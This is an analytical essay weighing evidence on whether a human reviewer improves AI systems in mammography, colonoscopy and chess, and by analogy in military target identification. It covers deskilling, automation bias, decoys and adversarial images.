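| One radiologist and the algorithm | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 | 1,295 |
| Algorithm only | 3,162 | 861 | 246 | 615 |
| Two radiologists and the algorithm | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 | 1,447 |

If the algorithm had been the only first reader, the programme would have found about as many cancers as with two radiologists and recalled about half as many women. The algorithm and one radiologist together found 15 more cancers than the algorithm alone, but led to 680 more recalls of women without cancer, or about 45 for each extra cancer.

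Many people would accept 45 unnecessary recalls to find one cancer, because a recall only leads to more tests. The military equivalent is an analyst who searches the objects the software did not flag. If that analyst raised 45 false alarms for each extra launcher found, the search might be worthwhile when a flag only leads to a second drone taking a closer look. It would be very hard to justify if a flag led directly to a strike.

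In the algorithm-only strategy, two radiologists still decided every recall. The algorithm flagged 2,916 women who were not diagnosed with cancer, and the radiologists dismissed 2,301 of those flags, or 79%. The hypothetical reviewer in the earlier example of 10,000 objects rejected almost the same share. Without the radiologists, the algorithm would have recalled 3,162 women instead of 861. This is good evidence that human approval can remove most of a machine's false alarms.

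The study by Dembrower and colleagues is weaker evidence that the human-machine team beats the best possible autonomous system. The researchers had set the algorithm's threshold for use alongside a radiologist, and a stricter one would have removed some of the false alarms without human help. Nobody yet knows how many real cancers the radiologists dismissed, because women who weren't recalled had no further tests. The researchers planned a follow-up to look for missed cancers.

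The radiologists also knew when two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious in a mammogram that the algorithm had flagged. Dembrower and colleagues think this led the radiologists to dismiss some correct flags, which would make the algorithm look worse at finding cancer. It probably also led them to dismiss more incorrect flags, so 861 recalls may be too low an estimate for a programme where the algorithm is the only first reader. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a related concern from the trial, that radiologists agreed too often with the algorithm's incorrect flags and too seldom with its correct ones.

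British radiologists were more pessimistic about another algorithm. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* reports that it had a higher recall rate than physicians, probably because it did not compare mammograms with earlier ones. The radiologists warned that the extra flags would overwhelm assessment clinics if nobody checked them, and that checking them would create much more work for radiologists.

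### Clearing normal mammograms without a doctor

A programme could also let the software clear the mammograms it tags as normal and have people read only the rest. PRAIM offers unusually direct evidence on this, because radiologists also read the mammograms tagged as normal and sometimes disagreed with the tag.

In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 mammograms as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, so only about 1% of these recalls were right. If all errors counted equally, overriding the software in these cases would have made the programme much less accurate. The recalls were worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, and that ignores the radiologists' time. At an average of 39 seconds per mammogram, reading all 154,891 once takes about 1,700 hours, or 84 hours for each cancer found.

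Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if radiologists had not read the mammograms that the software tagged normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything. Recalls would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer mammograms to read. The calculation uses existing readings and cannot include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

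The software corrected the radiologists far more often than they corrected it. It showed 2,233 alerts after a radiologist had judged a mammogram unsuspicious. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers without the alert. Nobody knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts involved cancer.

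Seeing the "normal" tag may also have made radiologists less likely to catch the software's errors. They spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Per 10,000 normal-tagged mammograms, they found 1.3 cancers in the AI group and 2.3 when neither reader used the AI viewer. This difference is consistent with automation bias, but it could also be due to chance or to the choice of cases, because the rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers and the radiologists chose which viewer to use.

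*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which an autonomous system screened 900 diabetic patients for eye disease without a specialist's review. The system had a hit rate of 87.2% and a false-alarm rate of 9.3%, which met the targets agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration. The trial doesn't show whether having a person check each case would have improved accuracy.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, concludes that the evidence needed to support replacing radiologists does not exist. Algorithms working alone had an average area under the ROC curve of about 0.89, but in a new programme the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. That range is a strong reason to test an algorithm locally before letting it clear any mammograms. It doesn't show that a human reader would make up for an algorithm's poor local performance,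 since the reader might accept its mistakes.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Most of these results come from radiologists who learned to read mammograms before they had AI. Their skills could decline once they rely on it. The study that drew the most attention to this risk was about colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

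Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

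The drop was statistically significant, but loss of skill is only one possible explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. The doctors may therefore have been seeing different patients and working faster. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), the Stanford gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou considers the missing data an important gap and thinks that differences between the patients probably remain after the adjustment.

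The results with the AI switched on give another reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had AI. In an earlier trial, the same software had raised detection by about 20%, so if the patients had stayed the same and the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the rate with AI should have been about 34%. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, the software helped less than usual, or the doctors had become worse even with its help. A change in patients seems at least as likely as a loss of skill.

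Budzyń and colleagues also point out that skill loss could distort trials of AI. If doctors in the group without AI use it on other days, they may perform worse than doctors who have never used it, and the AI will seem more helpful than it is. The same could happen in a military trial, so an army should measure its operators' unaided accuracy before they start using the software.

In a published reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be shifting their attention rather than simply getting worse. A doctor who relies on the software to spot growths might put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this becomes unsafe if hospitals don't preserve the skills people need when the software fails or gives misleading results. Budzyń and colleagues answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses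 and that better trials should test whether the effect is real.

### Later studies of skill loss

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no clear loss of skill among 13 doctors they followed through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They measured skill by how often each doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

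| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards. However, the results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. The inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

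The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people work without AI again. A temporary loss would fit a lapse in attention better than a lasting loss of skill, and it seems plausible for doctors who averaged nearly 28 years' experience and had used AI for only a few months.

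A third study, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, lasted three years and also found that doctors maintained their detection rates without AI. But the doctors used AI for some patients and not others throughout, and the researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) acknowledges that this makes it hard to isolate how AI use affects skill. The evidence so far doesn't establish that a few months of AI use damages experienced doctors' skills. It provides much less information about people who train with AI from the start.

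### Why a supervisor's skill matters

Skill loss is especially serious for someone who supervises a machine, because the supervisor adds accuracy only on the cases the machine gets wrong. It can also be hard to notice. Suppose software finds 90 of 100 rocket launchers and an analyst finds half of the 10 it misses, for a total of 95. If the analyst's skill drops by a fifth, the team still finds 94. But if jamming disables the software, an analyst who used to find 70 launchers alone will find only 56.

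People who supervise an accurate system also get little practice at catching its mistakes. In PRAIM, radiologists found one cancer for about every 7,700 mammograms that the software had tagged normal. Someone who checked 100 of these a day would catch one of the software's mistakes roughly every 15 working weeks. The hospital radiologists who rejected fewer of an AI's suspected blood clots over time may have learned to trust a good system or stopped checking carefully.

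The radiologists who dismissed most of the algorithm's false alarms in ScreenTrustCAD came from a group with a median of 17 years' experience. If radiologists saw only what the algorithm flags, it might be hard to train their successors. Dembrower and colleagues list radiologist training among the questions that AI-only reading would raise. An army that took its analysts off routine image searches could similarly have competent reviewers for a decade and then struggle to replace them.

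Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring people's performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular work or simulations with the AI switched off. Switching it off in real work may mean missing some cancers or targets. Simulations avoid that risk, and an army could use archived images with known answers, including more of the software's past mistakes than an analyst would normally see. Analysts who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual, so the army would have to include some of those images in their ordinary work without telling them.

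## Chess: how the human contribution changed as engines improved

Chess has the longest record of people working with a machine that went from weaker than the best humans to far stronger. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today's best chess programs, or engines, are much stronger than Deep Blue. Scharre took the idea of the centaur from chess, so his argument depends partly on whether chess centaurs beat engines, and for how long.

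### Kasparov's match in León

In June 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with a computer available to each player, a format he called Advanced Chess. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, each player had 60 minutes per game and could consult databases of old games in only two of the six games. The match ended 3–3, with two wins each. Kasparov then won a blitz play-off without computers, and a year later Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 at Advanced Chess, according to The Independent's *Chess* column.

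These matches can't show whether a person improves on an engine, because no engine played alone.

### The 2005 freestyle tournament

Freestyle tournaments let teams play against engines, because entrants could use any help they liked or leave an engine to play by itself. The best known were the eight PAL/CSS events, held online from 2005 to 2008. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first under the name ZackS. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, which are typical of club players, while most grandmasters are rated above 2500.

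Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone, and even to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* is one of many retellings that quote him. The results of the main stage, from ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), mostly fit:

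| Entry | Who chose the moves | Points out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| ZackS | Two amateurs with engines | 6.5 |
| V_Dobrov | A grandmaster, a strong colleague and engines | 5.5 |
| Dieb Fritz | Engines alone, on a four-processor server | 5.0 |
| Ares01 | Hydra on 32 processors, with some human intervention | 4.0 |
| Zor_Champ | Hydra on 16 processors, alone | 3.5 |

ZackS had also won the qualifying stage with 6 points out of 7, so its victory was not a one-match fluke. But the evidence is weaker than retellings suggest. ZackS won the final with one win and three draws. The larger Hydra machine, which many expected to win, was running software that had been installed two days earlier and not fully tested. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, so the event hardly shows that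 chess skill had stopped mattering.

"Weak human" is also a misleading description of the winners. Stephen was a statistician who had played over 10,000 engine games on the tournament's server, and Cramton later qualified for the final of the eighth event too.

### What the winning teams did

Cramton and Stephen describe their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each player then explored different lines, and they compared how the engines Shredder and Fritz evaluated the most promising ones. They thought their main strengths were opening preparation and knowing how each engine judged particular kinds of position.

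In the one game they won in the final, for example, they chose an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games, and at move 16 they played an idea he had found in a correspondence game. At move 23 they overrode the engines, nearly all of which preferred a quiet pawn move. They first moved their queen to force their opponent's queen onto a worse square, and made the pawn move on the next turn.

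Other successful teams worked in similar ways. Nickel writes in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) that a person can usefully decide how long to analyse, choose which lines to examine more deeply, compare programs, and pick between moves that the engine rates as equal. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (Ang, 2014) reports that the four-person team that won that year's event included a specialist in opening databases.

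The closest equivalent in targeting is a person who decides which objects deserve a second sensor or a longer look, rather than one who approves or rejects finished identifications. People also do some of the work before the game. In freestyle events, an engine using an opening book that a person had prepared still counted as playing alone, much as a fully autonomous weapon can rely on training data that people selected.

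Playing well with an engine may take different skills from playing well alone. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same people's results in ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments. Ability at ordinary chess was unrelated, or even negatively related, to success with an engine. An army that chose its reviewers by how well they identify vehicles unaided could therefore be selecting for the wrong skills.

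### Engines catch up

By 2007 an engine alone could win part of a freestyle event. A 32-processor machine called Mission Control finished first among 112 entrants in the open stage of the sixth tournament (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). It then came sixth in the ten-player final, behind a winning team that included the developer of the Rybka engine. Nickel later observed that centaurs (human-engine teams) did better in all-play-all events than in open events with short-notice pairings, because they had time to prepare for particular opponents.

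*Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) compared the moves of teams and engines with an engine's analysis to estimate how well they played. The paper converted the results to Elo ratings, the standard scale of chess strength, on which a player rated 100 points higher should score about 64%.

| Who played | Rating, all moves | Rating, first 60 moves |
|---|---|---|
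| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Freestyle finalists, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

The finalists' lead of 121 rating points over the engines of their time would mean scoring about 67% against those engines. Counting only the first 60 moves, the lead falls to 56 points, which would mean scoring about 58%.

Even the smaller lead is uncertain. Regan's separate analysis, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, compared performances from all eight PAL/CSS events with about as many by engines from the same years. Freestyle entries made up 85 of the 100 best performances when he counted how often moves matched the analysing engine's choice, but slightly less than half of the best when he measured average error. The teams may have matched more often because they tended to steer games into positions with only one reasonable move. Many of the engines' games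 had longer time limits, which may have reduced their average error.

Regan and colleagues concluded that the teams' advantage "does not survive to today", meaning 2013. Their figures show that 2013 engines had roughly caught up with the 2007–08 teams, but not whether a team using 2013 engines would have beaten those engines playing alone.

### Teams against engines in 2014

In the Freestyle Battle of 2014, thirty entrants played each other once, and each could choose in every round whether to play as a centaur (a human working with an engine) or let an engine play automatically. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against engines, drawn 59 and lost 13, a score of 56%.

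Centaurs had White, which moves first, in 54 of those 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so they would have scored about 54% if they had played equal numbers of games with each color. With so few games, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 60%. Nickel attributes the centaurs' advantage mainly to the opening, because it almost vanished when they gained nothing there.

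The centaurs also only broke even against a privately developed engine that ran on unusually powerful computers, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws, but they scored 58% against the other engines. Some of their advantage may therefore have come from better hardware, because entrants chose their own computers and many centaurs used two.

One game from the event shows how a person could help. Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check, but several engines rated it no better than a draw. He trusted them and played a different move, which led to an equal ending. His opponent was running the engine Komodo and saw it analyse the winning check while Günes was still thinking. In later tests, Stockfish took three minutes to find the check, Komodo seven and Houdini 80. A player who had compared more engines and given them more time could have won. Software could also do much of this by running several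 engines and extending the search when they disagree.

People also made mistakes that an engine playing automatically would not. In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, Molina (2014) lists 15 games, out of about 435, in which a blunder, software bug or early departure decided the result or may have distorted it. Seven of the 15 involved a mouse slip or a wrongly entered move.

### Why draws hide the human contribution

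In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, and the international federation allows engines. Decisive games used to be common. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, the American player Jon Edwards recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd, which ended in October 2022, with two wins and 14 draws.

Players drew 119 of the 136 games in that championship, or 87.5%, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. One competitor lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Without his games, the draw rate was 97% (116 of 120). The next final looked similar. In November 2023, a post in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* reported 55 draws so far, and another predicted that the only win might come from someone miscopying an engine's move.

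A draw seems to be the normal result when neither side makes a serious mistake. Once engines prevent nearly all serious mistakes, a better team has few chances to win. Suppose two identical engines draw 96 of every 100 games and win two each. A human partner who turned one of those draws into a win would account for a third of the team's wins, but would raise its score only from 50% to 50.5%. Detecting that increase reliably would take about 4,000 games.

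Draws can also hide harm, because a team can make a slightly worse move and still draw. But correspondence players evidently don't worsen their engines' play often enough to lose many games. Human involvement at this level seems neither to help nor to hurt results much.

One remedy is to start games from positions where one side has an advantage, as engine tournaments often do. A contributor to Uski's thread *ICCF tries to value draws* says the correspondence federation has begun an experimental tournament with such openings.

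### Whether a person still improves the engine

In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), Jon Edwards argues that people still contribute. He says that computers checked his new opening ideas and long manoeuvres, but that he inspired and directed them. He thinks engines are weak at long-term planning when the pawn structure is fixed. In one game, which ended in a draw, he spent 38 moves forcing his opponent to advance a single pawn one square, using a sequence that he says no computer would consider.

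The championship record gives him some support. Each pair of players met once, so he could have beaten the player who lost 13 games only once. At least one of his two wins was therefore among the four decisive games between the other players. But one win isn't enough to show whether he won because of his ideas, his opponent's mistakes or his "very powerful machines", and nobody entered the same engines without a human for comparison.

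Others argue, in line with the override formula, that a person can now do more harm than good to a strong engine's play. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, call such a person an "asymmetric error channel", although they think people can still add value by choosing and configuring engines. In a comment that avturchin (2018) reposted in *Gwern about centaurs*, the writer Gwern Branwen said that the centaur era in chess had lasted barely a decade, and that it should have been obvious that the human would become a "net liability".

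There is little direct evidence for this at today's engine strength. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 sets of chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found only seven that evaluated whether people and AI complement each other. Much of the recent work instead studies augmentation, or whether AI help improves a person's play. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), for example, found that occasional engine advice helped weaker players more when it accounted for how they were likely to continue.

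Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, compared simulated teams with each member playing alone. They paired Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. When the two disagreed, a third program chose which move to play. The teams played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish.

When Maia and Leela were about equally strong, Maia alone scored 40% and Leela 35%. A selector trained on the outcomes of earlier games raised the team's score to 54%. A hypothetical selector that could simulate the opponent's replies reached 80%. With the two strongest versions of Leela, no realistic selector beat Leela alone, though the hypothetical one still did.

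A weaker partner can therefore offer a much stronger one some good moves, but they are rare and hard to recognise. The 80% figure probably overstates the potential, because no real player knows exactly how an opponent will reply. The simulation also limited the human to suggesting single moves, which leaves out most of what winning freestyle teams did.

### How far the analogy with targeting holds

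A reader of Gwern's comment objected that games with full information and limited options are weak evidence about other human work. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had been happy to generalise from chess while centaurs were winning. He has a point about consistency, since anyone who cites the 2005 tournament in favour of human-machine targeting should also cite what happened afterwards. But the reader's objection still holds, and it weakens the chess analogy whether it is used for or against human-machine teams.

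Some of the differences make a human more useful in targeting than in chess:

- Both players and their engines can see the whole board. A chess player never gets the equivalent of the radio message about a captured vehicle, though a reviewer who sees only the software's image doesn't either.
- The rules of chess are fixed, so an engine can practise against itself and know the true result of every game. Targeting software has no comparable supply of realistic practice. It may therefore never get as far ahead of people as engines have.
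- A pawn can't be disguised as a queen. Opponents can steer a game towards positions that an engine evaluates badly, and Nickel lists this among the centaurs' advantages, but they can't falsify what is on the board.

Chess players also have the advantage of better feedback. A game produces a clear result within hours or months, and a stronger engine can later check every move, whereas an analyst may never learn whether a destroyed lorry was carrying rockets. Stephen could therefore learn from his thousands of engine games when an engine was unreliable.

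A bad override also does less harm in chess than in target identification. A position often has several moves of nearly equal value, so players can reject the engine's first choice without weakening their position much, whereas changing "bus" to "rocket launcher" is either right or wrong. The players in the 32nd championship also had 50 days for every ten moves. They rarely make an engine's play worse, but that is weak evidence of what a reviewer would do with 30 seconds per object.

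## Tests with deception and unfamiliar conditions

In war, unlike in chess, an enemy can disguise one object as another, which is probably the strongest reason for keeping a human check on targeting software. People may catch deception that a classifier misses, even if the classifier is more accurate in normal conditions. Adding a reviewer would then slightly reduce accuracy in those conditions but help protect against deception.

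### Three kinds of threat

The simplest threat is a change in conditions, with no attempt to deceive the software. When snow falls, the enemy brings in a new vehicle, or a tank loses its turret, the software has to classify images unlike those it was trained on.

Physical deception, such as decoys and camouflage, can mislead both people and software. An enemy can also make recognition software mislabel an object or an image by changing it in ways that a person would hardly notice or would dismiss as irrelevant.

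Some cases fall in between. Russia has laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said this would make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane, according to The Defense Post. Moore was describing a likely effect rather than a measured one. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* explains that the missiles likely to be affected were those that compare sensor images with stored ones. The tyres are real objects, but anyone looking at the satellite photographs can still see a bomber, so a human check could help if a person sees the image before the missile hits.

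### Recognising distorted pictures

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that people did far better than neural networks on distorted photographs. By 2021 the gap had narrowed. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) found that networks trained on larger image collections beat people on some kinds of noise, although people and networks still made different mistakes.

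Blur and noise are now common in the web images that models learn from. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. Nineteen students saw each image for 2.5 seconds and sorted it into one of 16 categories, such as bird, boat, or car and truck. The best model clearly beat the best person on three of the distortions. The two were about level on the other three, though people beat every model on the most severe version of one of these.

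Li and colleagues compared the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people in each condition, but a commander has to choose one model before knowing what the conditions will be. One strong model was 99.8% accurate on clean images, 88% on images with uneven lighting and only 25% on images with stickers. After training on the same distortions, it scored 98% with uneven lighting and 67% with stickers. Software can therefore recover much of its accuracy, but only after someone has collected examples of the new conditions.

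People and models also tended to fail on different images. Their scores ranged from 0 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 means that their errors overlap no more than expected by chance and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images. People could therefore still correct some of the models' errors.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouped an older set of distorted images by how hard people found them. Models usually did better than people on clear images, while people often did better on heavily blurred ones, which may resemble a distant vehicle seen through haze. But in 11 of the 65 conditions people were not measurably better than guessing, so they could not have corrected a machine's errors there.

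As of 2026, people no longer have a general advantage over machines at recognising everyday objects in bad pictures. They are still better with some distortions, though probably by less than these studies suggest. The most capable general-purpose models that Li and colleagues tested were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

### Military vehicles in snow and rain

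Detection software is trained on millions of photographs of birds and boats, but far fewer of armoured vehicles. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested freely available detectors on new military footage that no public model could have trained on. The footage showed people, civilian cars and military vehicles such as T-72 tanks, filmed in snowy Norway and rainy France, sometimes partly hidden by trees. The detectors only had to find each object and label it "person" or "vehicle".

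The best detector's average precision was 29.3%. This measure combines precision and hit rate across all thresholds, and it counts a detection only if the detector's box overlaps the true box enough. With a stricter overlap rule, no detector reached 10% on small objects seen from the air.

These scores somewhat understate how well the detectors would work in use. Some detections counted as failures only because the software's box left out a tank's gun barrel. The models had also never trained on military vehicles, which no army would accept in a real system. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the test can't show how much the snow reduced accuracy. Project Maven's software reportedly also lost accuracy in snow.

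Extra training on civilian drone footage raised one detector's score on aerial footage from 17.5% to 27.1%, but lowered its score on ground-level footage from 26.9% to 18.9%. Adapting software to one set of conditions can therefore make it worse in another. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on realistic military data is still essential. They did not test people on the footage, so the results show that software can fail badly outside its training, but they don't show whether an analyst would have done better.

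### Decoys that fooled people

People are also vulnerable to physical deception. In an article from NDU Press (2019), a pilot who flew in NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo recalls that decoys multiplied as the war went on. Pilots stayed above 10,000 feet to avoid Serbian air defences, which made it harder to tell a real tank from a fake one.

Sources disagree about how often the decoys worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nine Myths About Kosovo* rejects the claim that pilots mostly hit decoys. In 2000 Newsweek alleged that investigators had suppressed a report and inflated the number of successful strikes. *True Blue*, also in Air & Space Forces Magazine, denies this. That magazine belongs to an association that supports the US Air Force, so it is not neutral. Even a full count of the decoys hit would not show whether software would have been fooled more or less often than the pilots.

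In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of its rocket launchers. The Washington Post reported that they could be indistinguishable from real ones in Russian drone footage, and that they drew at least 10 cruise missiles within a few weeks. The figure came from a Ukrainian official, who had an interest in making the decoys sound successful. People watching the footage presumably made or approved many of these identifications, and another person viewing the same footage would probably have made the same mistake.

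Decoys can also work by taking up the defender's time. Russia has mixed decoy drones with armed ones, according to AP's *Operation False Target*, and launched at least 1,889 drones at Ukraine in October 2024, about 60 a day. An operator who needs a minute to identify a decoy may not have that long for each drone.

### Alterations aimed at the software

People do much better than software against alterations designed to fool software. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs so that a group of ten neural networks would mistake, for example, a cat for a dog or a spider for a snake. They then showed the photographs to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds each.

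People made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the originals or on photographs where the same alterations were applied upside down, which hardly affected the software. The alterations therefore did more than make the pictures harder to see. When neither available answer was correct, people tended to pick the one the alteration was designed to suggest. But Elsayed and colleagues say that people with no time limit are generally not fooled.

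Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that a small effect remains. People with unlimited time to choose between cat and dog misidentified 13.5% of the altered photographs and 8.9% of those with the alterations turned upside down. Some of that difference may be because the alterations covered useful details.

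In other experiments, people looked at two nearly identical copies of a picture for as long as they liked and chose, for instance, the one that looked more like a cat. With the faintest alterations, they chose the copy that the alterations favoured 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A neural network that the researchers had not used to design the alterations chose that copy 85.3% of the time.

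This is good evidence for a human check, at least against this threat. A reviewer with a few seconds and a clear view of the image should usually recognise the object despite an alteration that makes the software misidentify it. However, both studies used images of familiar things such as cats and dogs, and a reviewer might be more easily misled when distinguishing between two similar armoured vehicles.

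Reviewers might also learn to predict how software will be fooled. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often guess what label a machine had given a misleading image, and suggested that people could help defend against such attacks. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement between people and machines was weak and fell nearly to chance under tighter controls. The dispute matters less for a target reviewer, who has to recognise the object but doesn't need to know why the machine got it wrong.

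### A drone task with false cues

In all these experiments, people judged pictures without seeing a machine's answer, but a supervisor usually sees one. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by Britain's defence research laboratory, tested what happens when that answer is false.

Seventeen volunteers wore virtual-reality headsets and caps that recorded their brain activity. They viewed the ground from a simulated drone 25 metres up, saw one object at a time, and had 2.5 seconds to label it a target or a non-target. A marker over the object was red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. Baker and colleagues told the volunteers that the AI was imperfect and that they should judge for themselves. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

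Each volunteer worked alone. Baker and colleagues later combined the volunteers' recorded answers into every possible team of two, four, six or eight people. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the harder half of the task, which simulated night. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones. The published figures also imply that the cue was right about 83% of the time.

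| How the decision is made | All objects | Cue right | Cue false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the cue every time | about 83 | 100 | 0 |
| Majority vote of two people, ties broken at random | 84.5 | 91.7 | 46.5 |
| Majority vote of eight | 89.4 | 99.0 | 42.7 |
| Eight people, weighted by stated confidence | 91.1 | about 99 | 54.4 |
| Eight people's brain signals only | 91.4 | about 96 | 68.3 |
| Eight people's stated confidence and brain signals | 93.3 | 99.6 | 63.2 |

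Larger teams did better when the cue was right and slightly worse when it was false, which is how majority votes work. Adding voters tends to raise a group's accuracy if each voter is right more than half the time, but lowers it if each is right less than half the time.

The vote's 42.7% is a poor score for a choice between two answers, and Baker and colleagues call it a catastrophic failure. But an autonomous system using the same cue would have been wrong about all of those objects. Over the whole task, the eight-person vote beat the cue by about six percentage points.

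One person added much less. A two-person vote with random tie-breaking is, on average, as accurate as one of its members, so the second row shows roughly how a single operator would perform. That operator corrects 46.5% of the false cues and wrongly overrides 8.3% of the right ones. By the override formula, this improves accuracy only when the cues are right less than about 85% of the time, so one operator barely helped here.

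The same rates allow a rough test of the insurance argument. Suppose the cue is right 95% of the time in normal conditions and 60% of the time when an enemy is deceiving it. If the operator's habits stay the same:

| Conditions | Cue alone | Cue plus one operator |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 89.5% |
| Deception | 60% | 73.6% |

The operator gains 13.6 points under deception but loses 5.5 points otherwise. If all errors count equally, adding the operator helps only when deception affects more than about 29% of the objects. A reliable warning of deception would change this, because the operator could then accept the cue in normal conditions.

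The study provides limited evidence about deception, despite its title. The cues were false, but the objects were not disguised, so volunteers could ignore the marker and look at the object itself. Volunteers also never did the task without a cue, so the results don't show how many mistakes were due to the false cues and how many to poor light. Scores below 50% do suggest that the cues biased people towards the wrong answer.

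### What brain signals added

Baker and colleagues trained a classifier on each volunteer's brain activity from the first 0.8 seconds after the marker appeared, hoping to find a judgment that the cue had not yet biased. Simulated teams using only these signals got 60.7% of the false-cue objects right with two members and 68.3% with eight.

Adding the signals to people's answers and stated confidence gave the best overall results, which rose from 88.6% for two people to 91.5% for four, 92.6% for six and 93.3% for eight. For the largest teams, this was about two percentage points better than weighting answers by stated confidence alone.

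When the cue is right, the eight-person team scores about 96% using brain signals alone, compared with 99% by vote. On these figures, brain signals are more accurate than the vote only if more than about one cue in ten is false. The best member of each team, identified with hindsight, got 82.6% of the false-cue objects right, compared with 68.3% for brain signals. An army might therefore gain more by finding out which operators resist false cues than by recording everyone's brain activity.

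The brain-signal scores are probably too high, because Baker and colleagues seem to have tested each classifier partly on the trials they had used to train it.

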